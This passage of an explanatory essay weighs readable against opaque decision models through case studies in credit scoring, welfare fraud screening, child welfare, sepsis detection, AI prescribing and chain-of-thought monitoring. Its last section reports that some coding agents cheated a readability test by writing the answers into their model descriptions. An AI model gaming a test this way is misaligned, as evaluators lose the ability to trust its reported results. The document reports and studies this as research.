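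SCHUFA had built the old industry scores in 2016 from 2014 data. Since then, people had taken out more small loans and used more comparison sites. Andre Muhle, who headed the department responsible, said accounting for these changes would have improved the score significantly. Removing the inputs that were hard to explain then lowered its accuracy back to about the old level.

SCHUFA could therefore tell lenders that they would lose nothing compared with the old score, although they were missing out on a better one. Heise reports no figures, but suppose the old score had an AUROC of 0.84 and newer data would have raised it to 0.86. Among the 10,000 applicants in the earlier example, staying at 0.84 means missing 47 more defaulters. Lenders and borrowers bear most of that cost, even though SCHUFA gets most of the recognition for being transparent.

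SCHUFA's chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, also ruled out complex AI models because they would bring a further "loss of explainability". A large ensemble of trees would do so, but an additive model might have recovered some of the lost accuracy and still been readable by an expert. However, SCHUFA says that people should be able to calculate the score from their own data without any statistical knowledge, and few consumers could do that with an additive model's jagged curves. A model that every adult can add up will usually be less accurate than one that only a trained person can check.

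The new SCHUFA score, which runs from 100 to 999 points, started on 17 March 2026. BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score* says that twelve criteria replaced about 250 data points, which probably exaggerates the change. BIIA, an industry association, writes of twelve out of 250 *possible* criteria, and *Neuer Schufa-Score: Was Verbraucher offenbar nicht sehen* (Hesse, 2026) puts the previous number at around 100. SCHUFA also cut the weight of credit inquiries from 40% of the bank score to about 20%, and it now treats several inquiries within 28 days as one, so people lose fewer points by comparing offers.

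By June, vzbv had collected complaints that the score was still hard to follow. They came from consumer advice centres between March and May, and vzbv warns that they are selected, striking cases that can't show how common the problems are. One consumer had more than €300,000 in liquid assets, no debts and a score of 695. Others lost points for changing banks to avoid fees. Another wanted to correct the date recorded for a home address and learned that this would require an official certificate, at the consumer's own expense.

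Some of these people understood the score well enough to object to it. One objected to a particular criterion, asking what a flat had to do with a person's finances. Vredenburgh thinks institutions owe people both the rule and the reasons for it, and SCHUFA had done much better at providing the rule than the reasons. Other people couldn't find out why their rating had dropped when the new score came in, and got only general answers when they asked. The twelve published criteria weren't enough to explain the drop, because SCHUFA had never published the older score in full.

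SCHUFA says in its general guidance that the old and new scores can't be compared, because some criteria are new and others have different weights. It also says it is working on the problem of people losing points when they switch contracts. In August, a consumer advice centre told the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Kreditverträge* that the charge of unfairness to young people was only partly right.

A more serious criticism came in September, when the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that SCHUFA also sells a separate mortgage score. According to Hesse, lenders have been able to buy it since summer 2025 and request it about 300 times a week. Some large clients can also get extra information from a pool of 40 criteria, such as how many loans a person has. IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026) accepts that a bank shouldn't assess a €500,000 mortgage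 in the same way as a €5,000 consumer loan, but accuses SCHUFA of trampling on the trust it had just begun to earn.

SCHUFA replies that it never promised to offer only one score, and that the new one merely replaces the six industry scores by the end of 2028. But in 2024 it used the phrase "One score for all" and excepted only very individual models, so consumers had some reason to expect a single score. A lender that finds the new score's twelve criteria too crude can buy some of the missing detail through the extra products. This protects the lender's accuracy, but the applicant then faces a judgement she can't fully reconstruct. The courts are still deciding how much SCHUFA has to tell people about its scoring. ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that Germany's Federal Court of Justice sent four cases back to Dresden on 21 October.

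### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, caseworkers review each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit people at home. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019, the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of their applications, and save €2.4 million a year.

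Amsterdam had already used a simple "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender against applicants. For Smart Check, it chose an explainable boosting machine (EBM) with 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them, such as postcodes.

The city consulted a council of 15 benefit recipients and advocates while developing the model. Their comments led the city to cut the number of inputs and exclude age. In March 2022 the council still called for an end to the experiment. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running everyone through an algorithm was disproportionate.

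The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so its training data reflected which cases staff had chosen to investigate and how they had judged them, much as the pneumonia records reflected how doctors had treated asthmatics. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, investigators had marked more than half of the training cases as worth investigating, whereas the existing process flagged about 7% of people on benefits.

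The city tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without consequences for the applicants. It found that the model treated Dutch and foreign citizens differently, but the direction of the bias depended on the measure. These are the rates that Lighthouse Reports gives for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
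| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city judged fairness by the second row because it wanted each group to carry the same burden of needless investigations. By that measure, non-Dutch citizens were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. By the measure in the last row, Dutch citizens fared worse, since a larger share of those flagged had done nothing wrong.

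An imperfect model can't make all these rates equal when the groups differ in how often their applications are worth investigating. The figures imply that about 47% of Dutch citizens' applications and 60% of the others' were worth investigating. Part of that difference may be bias, because the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each training case counted. Suppose 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants were worth investigating. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, both groups contribute 50 such cases. Adjusting the remaining cases in the same way gives both groups equal rates in the training data. After the developers reweighted the real cases, the model wrongly flagged people with Western and non-Western nationalities at almost the same rate. Internal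 tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

The city then used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications in mid-2023. (Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August, and the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry to April to July.) The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, whereas the first version had been 14% more likely to wrongly flag men. It also wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than others. It sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding the applications that needed it.

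Lighthouse Reports thinks the city had set the threshold too low, which would be a predictable result of training on data where more than half the cases were positive. Raising the threshold would have fixed that problem. The reversal is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. If the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. The project team wanted another twelve months of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023.

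Readability did very little to expose these faults. The city found the bias by counting wrongful flags in each group, which it could also have done with a secret neural network. Since the model had no input for nationality, its 15 curves couldn't have shown how harshly it would treat foreigners. An official could have seen that more addresses raised the risk score, but would have needed other data to know who tended to have more addresses.

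The city's openness helped more than the type of model did. The council could object to the use of age because it knew the planned inputs. The city also gave journalists the code and several versions of the model, so they could test for biases that the city hadn't looked for. They found that parents were more likely to be wrongly flagged, and that the reweighting had made this worse. An organisation could allow the same checks on an ensemble of trees. The EBM did make it easier to see how an invented applicant's score was produced, and investigators could have used the same information to decide where to look. But neither published account shows that they made better decisions because of it.

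It is also unclear whether the city gave up any accuracy, because neither account compares the EBM with an opaque model. The main problems were unreliable labels and training data that looked nothing like ordinary applications. A more complex model trained on the same 3,400 cases would have had both problems. The project cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte, but the city would probably have spent most of that on any model.

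After the cancellation, Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, who, according to the city's own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that returning to a biased process is also a decision. The city promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times. The city held the model to a standard it never applied to the caseworkers. Defenders of opaque models complain about this double standard, but in this case the model was readable.

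### A simpler model for child-welfare calls

Since 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The model produces a score from 1 to 20, based on the estimated chance that the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening decisions* (Chouldechova, Benavides-Prado et al., 2018) describes how the model's developers compared regression with more complex methods such as random forests and boosted trees. Some of the complex methods ranked cases slightly better, but the county chose a form of logistic regression that drops the less useful inputs.

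This choice made the tool easier for outsiders to criticise. Gerchick, Jegede and colleagues object in *The Devil is in the Details* (2023) to inputs that record whether family members have ever been in contact with juvenile probation or public mental-health services, because people can't undo their past. A critic who can see that such a record adds to the score can argue about whether it should. With an ensemble of trees, the critic would first have to work out how the record affected different families' scores.

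The hotline staff benefited much less. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) found that the staff saw the score but not the factors behind it, and tried to guess what those were. The county had therefore accepted a slightly weaker model that its developers and critics could read, but that was effectively opaque to the people who used it every day.

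Readable weights also don't help when the model receives the wrong data. For a time, a technical fault gave the tool incorrect values for some inputs, so some of the scores were wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. Comparing the score with what the caller had told them and with the family's records gave them some protection, even without knowing the weights. This result is more encouraging than those of the experiments in which people followed faulty models, and these staff probably did better because they had information of their own.

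### Sepsis Watch

Duke University Hospital chose the stronger model when it introduced Sepsis Watch in its emergency department in November 2018. The system uses a neural network that follows a patient's measurements over time. *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis* (Bedoya, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) found that the network detected sepsis better than regression models, a random forest and bedside scores such as NEWS. Duke could have used one of those scores instead, which its doctors could have checked on paper.

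Duke's hospital designed a procedure that didn't require anyone to understand the network. *"The Human Body Is a Black Box"* (Sendak, Elish and colleagues, 2020) describes how a nurse from the rapid-response team watches a screen that sorts patients by risk. When the network rates someone as high risk, the nurse reads the patient's chart and phones the doctor in the emergency department. The doctor decides whether to start treatment, and the nurse tracks whether it happens. Duke also gave staff a short information sheet, similar to a drug label, that explained what the model was for, how its developers had tested it and when not to rely on it.

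The hospital avoided losing accuracy but took on more work. *Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) describes how, under the new procedure, nurses had to learn when to phone a busy doctor and how to present a warning from a system that gave no reasons. To persuade a doctor, a nurse had to look for evidence in the chart. This extra step has the advantage that the doctor hears reasons about the patient, which don't depend on a doubtful explanation of the network. Buijsman similarly proposes that an opaque model should direct people's attention and leave them to decide on other grounds.

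The procedure protects patients better against false alarms than against missed cases. Two people have a chance to notice if the network wrongly rates a patient as high risk, but if it wrongly rates a patient as low risk, no nurse phones and the patient depends on the usual care in the emergency department. Reading a scorecard might reveal what kind of patient the scorecard tends to miss. Duke can't read the network this way, so it has to check which patients with sepsis the network didn't flag.

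Duke could have used the same nurses and phone calls with an additive model, so the procedure isn't an advantage of the neural network. Duke's example shows that a hospital can use an opaque model responsibly if it pays for the staff. A small hospital without a rapid-response team would have to count those salaries as part of the cost of the more accurate model.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is testing a less demanding form of oversight in a pilot that began on 5 October 2026. An AI system from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that the system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400,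 and then checks a weekly sample.

These conditions limit the harm the system can do and test what it prescribes without anyone having to read its logic. How well they work depends on how common its mistakes are. If one prescription in 100 is wrong, there is a 37% chance of no errors among the first 100 patients and a less than 1% chance of none among the first 500. Assuming the reviewers could recognise such a fault, they would almost certainly find it before they moved to weekly samples. But if one prescription in 1,000 is wrong, there is a 61% chance of no errors among the first 500 patients.

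Rare mistakes can matter most. For example, doctors usually avoid prescribing retinoids, a common acne treatment, during pregnancy. If a system can prescribe a retinoid and its rules are simple, a physician reading them could immediately see whether it checks for pregnancy first. Reviewers who look only at prescriptions might need to see many patients before finding a case that shows the check is missing. They could find the problem sooner by testing the system on invented patients, but they would have to think of including some who are pregnant.

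For acne creams, this may be a reasonable risk. Most errors would do little damage, and a patient can stop using a cream that irritates her skin. The same schedule would be much harder to defend for drugs with rare but fatal side effects, because 500 patients might not include even one case.

### The monitorability tax

AI laboratories face a different choice, because their strongest models are all opaque. Before they answer, modern language models write out a series of reasoning steps called a chain of thought. A second model, called a monitor, can check this text for signs of misbehaviour, such as cheating on a task. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict a property of interest in a model's behaviour.

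This is a weaker standard than inspectability, since the written steps may misstate how the network reached its answer. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's post, argue that a monitor can be useful anyway if the text reliably helps it to detect the behaviour it is looking for. They measure this by multiplying two rates:

monitorability = share of real cases detected × share of other cases correctly cleared.

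A monitor that detects 90% of real cases and correctly clears 95% of the others scores 0.855, and random guessing scores 0.25. Most of the advanced models tested across 13 evaluations were fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly so. Reading the chain of thought worked much better than looking only at a model's actions and final answers. Longer chains were generally easier to monitor.

OpenAI also trained models of different sizes, the largest using about a hundred times as much computing in initial training as the smallest. It varied how long each model reasoned and compared models that performed about equally well. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could often match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and its reasoning was easier to monitor. A smaller network can do less of its reasoning in internal calculations, so it may have to write more of it down.

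OpenAI calls the extra computing that the smaller model needs a "monitorability tax". Suppose the large model uses four units of computing per word and writes 1,000 words, while the small one uses one unit per word and needs 6,000 words to do as well. The small model then uses 6,000 units instead of 4,000, so the tax is 50%. OpenAI also uses the term for a small loss of ability. If a developer has 6,000 units for either model, it could let the large one reason for longer and get somewhat better answers, but they would be harder to monitor.

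For a deployer, this resembles the choice between a scorecard and boosted trees, except that the deployer can spend more money and time instead of giving up accuracy. A platform that uses a language model to judge difficult posts could choose a smaller model and let it reason for longer, which would give the monitor more to check. Answers would also be slower, which OpenAI left out of its comparison and which would matter in a busy emergency department.

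The evidence for the tax is limited. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of the middle-sized models didn't fit the trend, possibly by chance. The researchers measured ability on mathematics, science and coding problems similar to those used in training, so a small model that keeps up on these might fall further behind on unfamiliar work. They suggest that developers may need to accept the tax as models become more capable and the stakes rise. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though its system card reports that the model's reasoning was less monitorable than its predecessor's.

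## Working out when the weaker model does less harm

Tests reveal a readable model's extra mistakes, but they usually miss faults that a person could find only by reading a model, because the test data contain the same faults. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that nobody can settle in advance whether a readable but less accurate system leads to worse outcomes than an opaque one. The rule below is only an illustration and can't settle the question either, but it shows a deployer which of its own estimates the answer depends on.

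### A break-even rule

Write *E* for the extra errors the weaker model makes in a year, and *p* for the chance of a serious hidden fault. Reading the model adds *d* to the chance of finding that fault before launch. If nobody finds it, it harms *H* people before someone discovers it. When all harms count equally, the weaker model does less harm if

*E* < *p* × *d* × *H*.

Suppose the weaker model makes 60 extra errors a year and the chance of a fault is 20%. Reviewers would find the fault 70% of the time in the weaker, readable model and 20% of the time in the stronger, opaque one, a difference of 50 percentage points. If the fault would harm 400 people, being able to read the model would spare an expected 0.2 × 0.5 × 400 = 40 people. That is less than the 60 extra errors, so the stronger model is safer. If outcomes arrive slowly and the fault would harm 1,200 people, the expected number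 spared is 120 and the weaker model is safer. The break-even point is a fault that would harm 600 people.

*H* should include only harm that tests miss, since *E* already covers the rest. The rule also assumes that the deployer replaces its model every year and that each new model brings a new chance of a fault. If the deployer kept the same model for three years, the extra errors would add up to 180 and the break-even point would rise to 1,800 people.

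Blattner and colleagues' condition for requiring transparency is about conflicts of interest, whereas this rule is about faults that nobody wanted.

### Changing one estimate at a time

| Change to the example | Break-even number of people harmed |
|---|---|
| None | 600 |
| 30 extra errors a year instead of 60 | 300 |
| 120 extra errors a year | 1,200 |
| Chance of a fault 5% instead of 20% | 2,400 |
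| Detection advantage 10 points instead of 50 | 3,000 |
| Each person the fault harms counts as five ordinary errors | 120 |
| Readable reasons are worth 20 errors a year | 400 |

An organisation that gets feedback quickly is more likely to notice a fault before it reaches the break-even point. A fault that harms 100 people a month reaches that point in six months. A hospital that learns within days which patients died has a good chance of noticing sooner, but a lender that predicts default within two years doesn't, because it may have to wait two years to see whether a prediction was right. If the fault makes it refuse people who would have repaid, the lender may never find out.

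The detection advantage shrinks if reviewers miss faults in the readable model, as experiments suggest they often do, or if the deployer gets better at checking the opaque one. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) gives some reason to expect a small advantage. In its tests, an opaque model reached an AUROC of 0.917, an additive model 0.900, and a predictor built from SHAP explanations of the opaque model 0.895. The paper concludes that a deployer can keep the opaque model's accuracy and lose little of what the additive model would have shown. But a predictor can match the outcomes closely and still reproduce a fault in the data, and its AUROC doesn't measure whether a person looking at the explanations would notice that fault.

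Harms are rarely equal, so a deployer has to choose how to weight them. The kidney study *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* states its weights openly. American hospitals offer donated kidneys to patients in order of priority, and some kidneys deteriorate before anyone accepts them. Skipping the queue can save such a kidney but is unfair to the patients skipped. The researchers count needlessly skipping the queue as half as bad as risking the loss of a kidney. If *q* is the chance that someone will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers, the expected harm is 1 − *q* from keeping to the queue and 0.5*q* from skipping it. Skipping is therefore better when *q* is below two thirds. A reader who thinks the two harms are equally bad can recalculate the threshold as one half.

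Irreversible harms deserve more weight because discovering the fault doesn't undo them. A lender can later offer loans to people it wrongly refused, but a hospital can't help a patient who has died.

The last row of the table adds a value for reasons. Suppose a lender refuses 2,000 people a year and values each reason that an applicant can check at a hundredth of an avoided error. That adds the equivalent of 20 avoided errors to the benefit of the readable model. People who believe that applicants have a right to reasons will object to weighing reasons against errors in this way, so the rule won't help them choose a model.

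### Credit, triage and moderation

The next table applies the rule to gaps that researchers have measured. The 20% chance of a fault and the 50-point detection advantage are assumptions in every row.

| Decision and readable model | Extra errors | Break-even number harmed | As a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity loans, one small tree, 10,000 applicants | 64 | 640 | 6.4% of applicants |
| Credit cards, additive model, 10,000 applicants | 10 | 100 | 1% of applicants |
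| Emergency triage, seven-line scorecard, 88,000 patients | 77 | 770 | 15% of critically ill patients |
| Hate speech, word-count model, 100,000 posts | 5,800 | 58,000 | 58% of posts |

The first row uses FICO's loan data. *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026), which Rudin co-wrote, reports that a single small tree classified 70.5% of these cases correctly and XGBoost 71.2%. The gap is smaller than the standard error of either figure, so it may not be real. If the gap is real, the tree is the safer choice when a hidden fault would wrong more than 6.4% of applicants. An error in handling missing incomes might well affect that many, but an error about people who had moved house twice probably wouldn't.

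The second row uses the gap between the EBM and boosted trees on the Taiwan data, and counts the extra good payers refused. If that gap is typical, a fault affecting just one applicant in a hundred would justify choosing the EBM, which should make the choice easy for many lenders.

Suppose an emergency department triages as many patients in a year as there were in the Boston test. The scorecard would miss about 25 more critically ill patients than boosted trees and raise 5,200 more false alarms. If we also assume that a false alarm does a hundredth as much harm as a missed patient, the scorecard's extra harm equals that of about 77 missed patients. A fault in the trees that made staff miss one critically ill patient in ten would harm about 510 people a year. The trees would therefore be safer even if nobody noticed the fault all year. If the department had enough spare staff for false alarms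 to do no harm, the break-even point would fall to 250 people, and the same fault would harm that many in about six months. A hospital that regularly checked which patients the model had missed would probably discover the fault before then.

The moderation row compares a word-count model with gpt-oss-20b on mixed posts from extremist groups and forums. A 50-point detection advantage is generous here, because few reviewers will read tens of thousands of word weights. With a 10-point advantage, a fault would have to affect 290,000 of every 100,000 posts to break even, which is impossible. The gap between the models may be much smaller on ordinary posts, most of which are harmless, but even with a tenth of the gap, the fault would have to affect 29% of posts. The stronger model is clearly safer here, at least if users can appeal and someone reads the appeals.

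### The estimate nobody can check

The main weakness of the rule is that a deployer can only guess the chance of an unknown fault, because it can't count faults nobody has found. It can estimate the weaker model's extra errors from tests. It can also plant faults in both models to see how many its reviewers find, and work out from past incidents how long discovery takes.

An organisation's own history helps a little. If a bank has launched 15 models and later found a serious fault in three, that suggests a 20% chance of a serious fault in any one model. But the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 48%, and some of the other 12 models may have undiscovered faults. Published stories such as the asthma case are a worse guide, since people rarely write about models that turned out to be fine.

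The guess is easier to discuss if the rule is rearranged to give a limit, the chance of a fault above which the weaker model is safer. With 60 extra errors, a 50-point advantage and 1,200 people at risk, the limit is 10%. With 400 people at risk, it is 30%. If everyone involved puts the chance well above the limit, or everyone puts it well below, they can agree on a model without agreeing on a number. If their guesses fall on both sides, as the bank's interval does when the limit is 10%, they can't use the rule to choose.

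Very different risks can also have the same average harm. A 20% chance of harming 1,200 people and a 1% chance of harming 24,000 both average 240 people harmed, but a hospital may reasonably try harder to avoid the second.

### Using the opaque model as a benchmark

A deployer who can't tell whether this guess is right may still be able to narrow the accuracy gap. For example, they could let the readable model make every decision and use the opaque model only to find what the readable one misses.

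The method comes from psychology. In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), researchers trained a neural network to find out how well they could predict people's answers to moral dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare. They then kept adding features to a simple model of rational choice until it was about as accurate as the network.

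A lender could do the same with past loans by listing the borrowers whom the scorecard got wrong and the ensemble got right, looking for what they had in common, and adding or changing a line in the scorecard. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) describes how to automate this process, again for models of human behaviour. A foundation model called Centaur identifies the predictable cases that the readable model misses, and a reasoning model proposes changes to the readable model.

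The opaque model makes no decisions here, so every decision remains readable. But it doesn't help with a fault that both models share, and it can lead the team to bring back a fault they have removed. Suppose doctors correct the asthma line in a pneumonia scorecard. On the old records, the scorecard will now overestimate the risk for asthmatics, while the opaque model predicts it accurately. A team that trusts the opaque model too much might mistake the correction for an error and undo it. Someone with medical knowledge therefore has to approve each change.

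### Passing on the hard cases

Alternatively, the readable model can decide clear cases and pass the rest to an opaque model or a person. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) defines the transparency of such a hybrid as the share of cases that the readable part decides. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) says this definition lets researchers measure the trade-off between accuracy and transparency.

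*When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three rules for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Two rules predict "no" for people aged 30 or over, one for those with no earlier crimes and the other for those with one to three. The third predicts "yes" for people aged 24 to 30 with more than five earlier crimes. A random forest makes the prediction for everyone else.

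Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, explain how to build a tree of this kind. Each leaf gives an answer or passes its cases on, so a person can always see why the tree kept or passed on a case. Take a leaf with *n* training cases, on which the tree makes *t* errors and the opaque model makes *b*. The leaf should pass its cases on if

*b* + λ*n* < *t*,

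where λ is the price of an unreadable decision. Suppose that a leaf contains 100 borrowers and that the tree gets 30 of them wrong and the opaque model 22. At a price of 0.05, passing them on costs 22 + 5 = 27, which is less than 30. At a price of 0.10 it costs 32, so the tree keeps them.

A lender can apply this test to a tree it already has. On 15 real datasets, the error rates of this simple method and two more sophisticated ones differed by no more than 0.6 percentage points on average. The sophisticated methods did better on artificial data in which the opaque model was much more accurate for some kinds of cases than for others.

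Heile and colleagues use a chain of small trees, each of which passes its hard cases to the next, with XGBoost at the end. By sending XGBoost about 40% of cases, they came within two percentage points of its accuracy on all 25 datasets. A two-point gap would still mean 200 extra errors in 10,000 decisions. When they sent XGBoost at most 25% of cases, the results varied. On California house prices, the chain matched XGBoost's accuracy of 91.0%, compared with 88.9% for a single tree. On the FICO loans, a single tree made 64 more errors per 10,000 than XGBoost, and the chain avoided only about 4 of them.

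The kidney study uses two readable models, and a model's recommendation counts only if its whole 99% confidence interval falls on one side of the threshold. If neither model meets that condition, or the two disagree, the decision passes to a person or, in the researchers' tests, to XGBoost. This happened with 6.5% of kidneys. The researchers also asked an AI agent to compare the readable rules with medical literature, but they told it to prioritise rules that recommended skipping the queue because of high creatinine, so this didn't test whether it could find an unsuspected fault.

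A hybrid leaves its hardest decisions uninspected. Heile and colleagues found that the opaque model's error rate on the cases it receives can be more than ten times the readable part's error rate on the cases it keeps. The people whose decisions are least certain therefore can't read the rule behind them. Some hybrids are mostly opaque. Kanziga and colleagues' hybrid matched XGBoost on the Taiwan data, but by their measure its scorecard supplied at least 90% of the result for only 6.3% of borrowers.

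The unreadable decisions may also fall mainly on certain groups. Jabbar Zare and colleagues trained thousands of hybrids on three datasets and compared how often different groups got a readable decision. The difference was usually largest when the readable part handled between a quarter and three quarters of cases, and in several settings it came close to 100 percentage points. In the data on reoffending, African-American defendants were generally less likely than others to get a readable decision. The researchers could largely remove these differences, with little loss of accuracy, by limiting them to five percentage points during training. But equally accurate hybrids still often gave readable decisions to different individuals.

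### Letting a strong AI design a readable rule

A deployer can also use an opaque model to write the rule, then make the decisions with the rule alone. In *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026), a language model suggests yes-or-no questions about patients, such as whether a measurement has fallen by a certain amount. A conventional program tests each question on patient records and discards those that predict poorly or overlap too much. Other language models reject implausible questions and assemble a checklist, which gives one point for each "yes".

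One of the checklists estimates the risk of death for people with cystic fibrosis. Patients get one point if their lung function is at most 50% of the expected value and another if it is at most 30%. They also get a point for a steep decline from their best result in five years, and one for long courses of intravenous antibiotics. Two points mean high risk. A doctor can immediately see that lung function of 30% is enough for a high-risk rating, because it earns the first two points, and can ask whether that is right.

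On eight hospital tasks, the checklists averaged an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.72 for logistic regression and 0.73 for a decision tree. A language model that wrote checklists without the testing program reached only 0.59. The study didn't compare the checklists with an opaque model, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a hospital would lose by using them. Of 18 clinicians who were told to assume equal accuracy, 67% preferred the checklists to scorecards from an existing program. Reading a finished checklist won't reveal a useful question that the language model never suggested. The method also doesn't require equal treatment of different groups, so a hospital has to test for that separately.

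The individual linear rules of Eisenberg and colleagues come closer to the accuracy of opaque models. Over 386 comparisons, they were on average 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the foundation model that helps to fit them. But an applicant can't tell from her rule whether an input with a weight of zero influenced which past borrowers the network compared her with.

In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had coding agents invent new kinds of readable model for predicting numerical outcomes. They tested readability by giving a language model each model's printed description and asking it questions, such as what the described model would predict for a given case. One of the new models came close to the best opaque method in average accuracy rank and passed 71% of the readability tests, compared with 17% for the opaque method. No people took part, so we don't know whether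 a loan officer would find the descriptions equally clear.

Some of the agents cheated by writing answers to the test questions into the descriptions. Singh and colleagues caught this with new questions that the agents hadn't seen. A deployer could more easily overlook that in some of the inventions, including the one that passed 71% of the tests, the printed equation is a simplified version of the model that makes the predictions. The equation looks like the model itself but is a post hoc explanation. A deployer that wants an inspectable model should make its decisions with the printed equation and measure how accurate that equation is.
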